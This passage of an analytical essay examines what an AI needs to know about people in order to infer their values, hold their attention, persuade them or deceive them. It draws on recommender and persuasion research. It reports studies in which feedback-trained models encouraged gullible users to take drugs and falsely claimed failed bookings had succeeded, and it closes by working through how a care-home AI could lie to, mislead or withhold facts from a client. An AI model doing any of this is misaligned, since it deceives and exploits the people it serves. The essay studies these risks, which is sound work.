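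Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and people make many of them about each other without noticing.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to a kind of empathy that people evolved, much like the comparison with ourselves that Stich described. An AI might not have this empathy. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong."

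The commenter Veedrac objected that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be making a factual mistake. He compared preferences to temperature, where the choice of scale is arbitrary but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replied that an outside observer wouldn't have to describe people as having any particular preferences, though people can use their own empathy and reflection to define those preferences. Veedrac's example is strong because hardly anyone would question the assumption that people want to avoid agony. The bakery example is harder because two sensible people who knew the brother well might disagree about what he values.

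An AI that predicts people well will know a great deal about the assumptions they share, whether or not it adopts them. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the angels suggested that an AI could treat drinking coffee as a mistake, because the drinker would rather not need it. By similar reasoning, it could treat *not* taking heroin as a mistake, because people who tried it would want more. Almost everyone would reject the second idea, and a good predictor of people would know that. Similarly, an AI that can predict that Marta will call her brother weak-willed has learned how she explains his behaviour. The theorem is therefore consistent with the AI knowing what people would count as a mistake. But people may disagree about what counts as one, and the AI's predictions alone won't show who is right.

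Examining how someone reaches a decision can provide further evidence of what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and think that the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her decision is the same either way, but she bases it on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. An observer who could follow her thoughts could tell which motive she had, if they knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

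### Working out values from other values

Even if an AI has the right assumptions, people will never show it how they feel about most possible events. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). Statistics can help with familiar things, such as recommending music, but not with unprecedented events. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI can often work out how someone would feel about something new from what else they value. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health.

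On this view, the value of an outcome is its worth for its own sake, plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 30% to 10%, which is worth 20 to her. If she rates the injection itself at −2, the vaccination is worth 18. An AI that sees her get vaccinated and knows what she believes about vaccines can also work backwards to infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict how she would feel about a new treatment.

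De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers have neglected this structure because they represent values with a utility function, a list of how much a person values each outcome. Such a list can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid the flu.

His argument gives an AI an efficient way to predict verdicts on new proposals, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. To infer that Miriam dislikes the flu, the AI must assume that she pursues her own good reasonably well, which is an assumption about her planner. It must also know how much she cares about things for their own sake.

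De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is harmless. The AI can predict that he will keep smoking until he learns the facts, but to help him, it has to choose between what he wants and what he would want if he knew the truth. People also disagree about how to define the latter.

### What a predictor can leave open

Armstrong calls two accounts of a person's preferences "prediction-identical" if they predict the same behaviour. Observing that behaviour can't make one account more likely relative to the other, and choosing between them wouldn't improve any prediction. If an AI needs people only as a means to its own goal, and only their behaviour matters to that goal, it gains nothing from knowing which account is right and can use whichever is easier to compute with. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly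 looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same behaviour as the players', since their exact reward can be impossible to recover.

Marta's phone calls are a different case, because the two accounts of them lead to different predictions once the waiting list closes. An AI that has to cope with such changes, or that causes them, has an instrumental motive to find out which account is right. But it no longer has this motive when the remaining accounts lead to the same predictions about everything people might do.

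This also holds when the AI is itself the cause of the behaviour. Suppose it tells Marta a frightening story about falls, and she signs with the home that evening. Perhaps the story made her value her father's safety more, and she signed for good reason. Or perhaps her values are the same as before and fear overrode her judgement. An AI that earns a commission when she signs can use the story without deciding which is true. (Systems that learn from clicks raise the same question whenever someone clicks on something they may later regret.)

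People's explanations of their own behaviour can still matter to a predictor, because people act on them. The brother may decide that he has been weak-willed and ask his colleagues not to bring cakes to the office, or decide that he has been too anxious and start walking past the bakery. An AI that sells cakes needs to predict which explanation he will believe, but it doesn't need to know whether he is right.

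## Systems trained on clicks and approval

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see on social media, have much the same incentives as the AI that sells cakes. Social media companies typically make their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023. For each post, the system predicted whether the user would take each of ten actions, such as replying, reposting, or lingering for at least two minutes. A system like this has an instrumental reason to predict what Marta will do when a video about old people falling appears on her phone at midnight. It has such a reason to predict whether she will be glad she watched the video only if that affects what she does later.

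### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Platforms commonly treat engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent, as a sign of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

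In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. They call p the content's *moreishness*. If the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, it also gives up W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. It decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a net gain from the visit.

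A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self wants to stop, which takes 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items on average, which give the user nothing and so have a net value of −W each. The average session is 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p) items long, and its average value to the user is (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

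Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that the platform makes its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, sessions become almost three times as long and lose nine-tenths of their value. The platform could also have reached 14 items by leaving p at 0 and making content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at about 0.93. Sessions would then be worth 28 to the user. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two cases apart, even if the people running it want users to be happy.

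In this example, sessions are longest when p is about 0.91, where the user gains nothing overall from the app and is about to quit. A system can't detect this from session lengths, because they keep rising until the user leaves. So a system that maximizes engagement benefits from modeling the user's reflective self, but only well enough to predict when that self would quit.

The model assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. If Marta expects ten minutes of videos every night but always stays for two hours, she may never quit, and the system can ignore her reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues also count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Moreish content can also be good for people. If enjoyment rises with moreishness, so that v is 3 + p in the example,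 the user does best when p is about 0.55.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected two sets of posts: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline, since a feed full of angry posts might only have meant that people chose to follow angry accounts. The participants then read all the posts in random order and described each one's tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

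The table shows how the posts Twitter selected differed from the recent posts, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| How much users wanted posts like these | +0.06 |
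| How much users wanted political posts like these | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with its engagement-based ranking than with posts shown newest first. The ranking therefore achieved its purpose, even though it selected political posts that people wanted less. But users slightly preferred its selection overall, so predicted engagement partly reflected what they wanted.

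Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and picked the ten they said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Most of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The ten posts came from a pool of only about twenty, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a platform with more posts to choose from might do better. But people rated the posts quickly, one after another, and someone who said she wanted to see attacks on her opponents might not endorse that wish after thinking about it.

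A newer audit of the same site, now called X, compared its ranking with people's general values (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers asked 715 Americans how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

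The explanation may be that people reply to posts to argue with them. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

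If they are right, the ranking system has learned something about people's values. Which posts will draw Marta into an argument depends partly on what she cares about. But the system uses this only to predict her replies. A post about care homes that she is happy to discuss and one that ruins her evening count the same if she replies to both.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Companies also train language models on people's approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what can go wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

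In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked a model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea.

Real therapy clients don't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to give those users bad advice, such as encouraging drug use, and to give the others sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others made their own decisions. The model also learned to target the 2% when their descriptions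 didn't suggest gullibility, so the exact cue wasn't important. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers built the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people have it. It does show how little information a model needs to exploit such a weakness. The model needed some sign of which users would reward encouragement, but it didn't need information about why they would or how they would feel about it a month later.

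A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the case doesn't show what the reward would have done alone.

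### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from people's ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers, and whether they are overrepresented depends on what raters like.

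Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people preferred the more agreeable answer in three large collections of human ratings. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

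The ratings differed more when users made unsound moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare answers for a study of diverse values, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. A model that learns from ratings may therefore learn quite different things about people depending on whom the company asks and how it asks them.

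*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. If so, models learn some flattery by imitating text rather than by learning what pleases the people who rate them.

Flattery also takes very little knowledge of the person. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (*Locating Sycophancy*, 2026) describes a test in which eleven models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. To do that, a model only has to detect which side the user is on. It can agree with Marta that her brother is selfish and agree with her brother that Marta is controlling.

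Giving a model more information about a user seems to make it more agreeable, but at least part of the effect can't come from what the information reveals about that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Including a past conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person.

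These systems mostly had to learn people's weak points, such as which posts they can't ignore and whether they will reward someone for agreeing with them. A weak point is usually easier to learn than a value because the click or thumbs-up comes within seconds. But weak points and values overlap. Suppose Marta watches videos about falls because she is afraid for her father. A system that had learned this could hold her attention with another topic, perhaps strokes, when she tired of those videos. A system that had learned only that she watches videos about falls would have to find the next topic by trial and error.

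### When regretful users leave

People who regret the time they spend on an app may stop using it, so a company that cares about next year's revenue has a reason to find out what they regret. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. In the example where p is 0.9, users would want to see 5 items on average but would see 14, and the platform would learn from this gap that its content was too moreish.

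Many platforms now train models to predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and use the predictions in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that at several platforms, the predictions of at least one such model correlated with whether users kept coming back in the long run. Predictions for some other surveys did not, and there was no clear public evidence about the link at the time.

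Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people, straight after a video, how well it matched their interests. When Meta's older rules had marked a video as a match, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. With a model trained on the survey answers, people agreed 63.2% of the time. The model also identified 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, compared with 45.4% for the older rules.

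Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos up or down in the feed and tested the change on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. More users also kept coming back. These gains came from learning something about users' interests that Meta's older rules had missed. This is good evidence that companies competing for users can benefit from modeling what users want as well as what they click on.

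But the survey measured ordinary desires, not reflective judgement. Marta could truthfully answer that videos about falls match her interests a great deal and still wish she had gone to bed instead of watching them.

*Retentive Relevance*, another study by Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), shows how a company may choose which survey question to ask. It compared three questions across 18 countries: whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers to the last question best predicted whether people came back the next day, and did so better than records of their clicks and likes. When the platform used predicted answers to this question in its ranking for 14 days, engagement and retention both rose.

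People's answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether the video was worth their time. Because the correlation is imperfect, a platform that ranks by the answers about returning will sometimes show people videos they would call a waste of time. Bakhshi and colleagues preferred the question about returning because it predicted behaviour, so its success doesn't show that people would approve, on reflection, of what keeps them coming back.

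People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in a live-chat experiment who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. When OpenAI withdrew the 2025 GPT‑4o update, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). That change should reduce flattery for users who eventually tire of it, but not for those who keep enjoying it.

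Training over longer periods might make manipulation worse, since a model could manipulate someone over many conversations. Williams and colleagues trained their model on up to ten exchanges at a time instead of one or two, and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

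The best evidence about regret comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They used an automated tool to find cases where the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average.

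Some of these users later changed their minds. In about fifty cases, people sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some said the message hadn't sounded like them. In about fifty other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most went on believing. Sharma and colleagues could only see regret that people expressed in the same conversation, so others may have regretted it later. A company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to predict the first group's regret, because those people may leave, but it has no such reason to predict what the second group would think if they learned the truth, unless they are likely to learn it.

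## What persuasion requires knowing about the listener

Systems trained on clicks and ratings find people's weak points by trial and error. But an AI trying to get something specific from a person, such as a signature, may have to argue for it. Suppose the nearest care home uses an AI to talk to families, and the AI is trying to get Marta to sign this month.

The AI could give Marta facts, such as how long old people who fall at home tend to lie there before anyone finds them. This requires knowing more about falls than about Marta, since almost anyone with an 84-year-old father will care.

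An AI could appeal to something a listener values, for example by describing a move as a duty to her family. It would need to know that family duty matters to her, or at least to people like her.

An AI could exploit a bias, such as people's tendency to judge the same choice differently when it is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on how such wording affects moral judgements and found a shift of about half a standard deviation, though they also found evidence of publication bias. An AI that tells Marta that nine in ten residents never fall, rather than that one in ten does, only needs to know how people in general respond to wording.

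It could also tailor its argument by choosing facts, values or wording to suit Marta. Tailoring helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose an argument about safety moves every family 10 points towards signing on a 100-point scale, while an argument about dignity moves a third of them 12 points and the rest 4. An AI that can't tell the families apart uses the safety argument on everyone and gets 10 points. If it knows which families respond better to the dignity argument, it averages about 10.7, only 0.7 points more. Switching to the dignity argument gains 2 points with the right family and loses 6 with the wrong one, so the AI should switch only when it is more than 75% sure the family will respond better to it.

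### Facts and personal details

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The model tried to persuade the participant of a particular position, using a strategy such as storytelling or citing evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

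| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.43 |

The researchers tested three ways of using personal details. Some models saw the participant's initial rating and explanation of it. Others were trained on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as age and political party. In the third, a second model used all of these details to choose between possible replies. None of these methods added as much as one point.

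Models told to use facts moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can". Two strategies that depend more on the listener did worse than that plain instruction. One was putting the issue in different moral terms, and the other was deep canvassing, in which persuader and listener exchange personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

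Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better.

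A model that knows a lot about housing or immigration can do all this while knowing little about the person it is talking to. It does need to know what people in general want. The claim that a policy would shorten hospital waiting lists is an argument for it only because nearly everyone wants shorter waiting lists. But a model can learn such common desires from newspapers.

Even the models given no personal details learned something about their listeners from their replies. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of the difference may come from the model answering each person's objections, though a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more claims. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which is less than the full value of knowing the listener.

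### The debates with GPT-4

A smaller experiment seemed to show that personal details matter much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person online for about ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

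People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts about them had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without the facts. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were only 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The true effect could be large or close to zero, so the two experiments may not disagree.

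If the effect is real, the format of the debates may explain it. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, and a persuader with so little room has to choose its arguments carefully. Suppose there are ten arguments for the care home and only one would move Marta. An AI that knows nothing about her has a 10% chance of picking that argument if it can make only one, but is sure to include it if it can make all ten. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts affected which points GPT-4 raised, since its writing style was much the same with and without them.

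Other studies have found mixed results on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes were, on average, no more persuasive than a good generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still lists findings on both sides.

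### Outtalking the experts

Later experiments suggest that an AI can make up for not knowing its listener by saying more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British politics. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, had researched the issues in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved listeners by 4.6 points more.

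The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

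Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. Or, as with the ten arguments for the care home, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener responds to. In that last case, people differ in which arguments persuade them, but the AI doesn't have to know which argument will persuade which listener.

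A similar approach worked when money was at stake. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with everybody, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet in Park and colleagues' money games, a later Claude model predicted individual choices no better than guessing the average. An AI may therefore be able to make people give more without being able to predict how generous each person is.

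### Arguing in the listener's moral terms

The best evidence that knowing people's values helps a persuader comes from studies of *moral reframing*, or arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, based their experiments on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more weight on the other three.

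People seldom reframe their arguments unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance to win $50 if they succeeded. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness and 34% contradicted conservative values. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to care or fairness.

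Feinberg and Willer then wrote their own reframed arguments and tested them against the usual ones. For example, they argued for universal health care by saying that having more uninsured people leads to more infected and diseased Americans.

| Position | Audience | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Extra support on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) | Conservatives | Fairness | Purity | 0.38 |
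| High military spending | Liberals | Loyalty and authority | Fairness | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Fairness | Loyalty | 0.58 |

In the marriage experiment, some participants read about the history of skiing instead of an argument. Conservatives who read the loyalty argument were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about skiing, so the loyalty argument increased their support rather than just annoying them less than the fairness argument did.

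Attempts to replicate such results have often failed, at least for environmental messages. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) tested messages about loyalty, authority and purity on 705 Americans. None narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals more than an ordinary environmental message did. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two studies that failed to replicate a positive result from the 2016 paper *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*.

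ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that its successful messages moved Americans' attitudes by 1 to 4 points and that none increased donations. A message about protecting the purity of American land was among the more effective. But the messages' effects varied little between political parties, so the purity message's success probably didn't depend on a particular appeal to conservatives.

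*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) suggests that a persuader may gain little from knowing a listener's politics. The researchers asked 375 Americans for their views on nine moral issues, then asked again a week later, this time showing some of them a short argument for each position. On a scale from −100 to 100, arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points compared with no argument. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives by 8 points and had no clear effect on liberals. A persuader who always appeals to care and fairness would therefore do just as well without knowing the listener's politics.

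Knowing an individual's values may be more useful than knowing their party. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 participants, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value worked modestly better. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives, which may be why tailoring messages to a person's party often fails.

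A persuader can also learn what someone values by listening. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes a field experiment by Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, an abortion-rights organisation. Its canvassers listened for the moral values of 1,034 voters and tailored their appeals to them. The conversations made people much more interested in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. An earlier study of long conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes, but tailoring may not be the only difference between the two studies.

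An AI could do the same with Marta. It also has an advantage over the people in Feinberg and Willer's first experiments, who may have been reluctant to use moral arguments they didn't accept. An AI whose only goal is to get her signature can argue from duty, fairness or loyalty, whichever she responds to.

### Larger and longer-lasting changes of mind

So far, successful persuaders have needed to know their subject, what most people want, and what the listener tells them. Knowing the listener's moral values has sometimes helped a little. Nobody has needed to know what a listener would conclude after long reflection, let alone under ideal conditions.

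But most of these changes of mind were temporary. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable after four and a half months.

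*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. GPT-4 had to know which theory each person believed, but people can report that themselves.

If the care home needs Marta's fees for five years, its AI could talk to her again whenever her confidence fades. This would take regular access to her but not much more knowledge. To change her mind permanently without further conversations, the AI would have to predict what her brother, her father and the doctor will say to her afterwards, and how she will weigh it against what the AI told her. That means predicting her reflective judgement, which no persuasion experiment has yet required.

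An AI also needs to know more when it has to persuade one particular person. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it. That rate would be very useful to a political party, but an AI that needed Marta's signature would fail about half the time. It might fail more often, because the researchers paid their participants to take part and Marta can close the window. To keep her reading, the AI may need to know what she is worried about this week. If it leaves out facts that count against the home, it also has to know which of them would change her mind if her brother mentioned them.

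## What concealment requires knowing about people's objections

Suppose the nearest care home lost its night nurse in October, and since then one care assistant has looked after both floors from ten until six. The home's AI is trying to get Marta to sign before she finds out. It can lie to her, mislead her with true statements, or say nothing, and each requires different knowledge about her.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

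*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. Deception is broader, and the philosopher Thomas Carson describes it in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. A lie deceives only if someone believes it, so to deceive Marta, the AI has to be right about how she will react.

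If the AI tells Marta that a nurse is on duty, it has to predict whether she will believe it. It could also *palter*, or mislead her with a true statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, though she went on a date with him last night. The AI could tell Marta that the home has employed registered nurses for thirty years, but it would then have to predict what she will infer from this about tonight.

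Keeping quiet works best if Marta already has a false belief. Perhaps she met the night nurse in September and assumes he still works there. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to let someone go on believing something false, or even to let them go on not knowing something true. Others reply that merely not knowing something is different from being wrong about it. The difference matters to the AI whether or not both count as deception, because Marta may ask who works at night if she has no idea, but probably won't if she thinks she knows.

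### Which facts need hiding

The AI has to know what Marta already believes, or it may deny something she has never suspected. It also has to know how she will interpret what it says. If she trusts the AI so little that she suspects even its true statements are meant to mislead her, reassuring her about the nights will only make her wonder about them. And the AI has to know what would prompt her to check, such as ringing at midnight and getting no answer.

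An AI could make all these predictions without knowing what Marta wants, but it couldn't work out from them which facts to hide. There are thousands of things she doesn't know about the home, including the make of the boiler and the name of the laundry. The AI hides the night staffing because she would refuse to sign if she learned about it. To pick out that fact, the AI has to predict her *informed objection*, the objection she would make if she learned a particular fact.

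Marta's informed objections can differ from her present verdicts. She approves of the home today, but would object tomorrow if someone told her about the nurse. Yudkowsky doubted that a hostile AI would work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts. But an AI trying to keep people from learning the facts has a reason to work this out, at least for one fact at a time.

The step is small because everything else about Marta stays the same. Perhaps she would object only because she wrongly thinks the law requires a nurse at night. The AI has to predict that objection even though it rests on a mistake. Some philosophers would define Marta's good by what she would want if she were fully informed, but a fully informed Marta wouldn't make this mistake.

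An AI can't easily learn about informed objections from its own successes. When it conceals something successfully, the other person never finds out and so never objects, and the AI can't tell whether they would have objected if they had known. It has to rely on cases where a secret came out, but a language model has plenty of these to learn from because people write a great deal about being misled.

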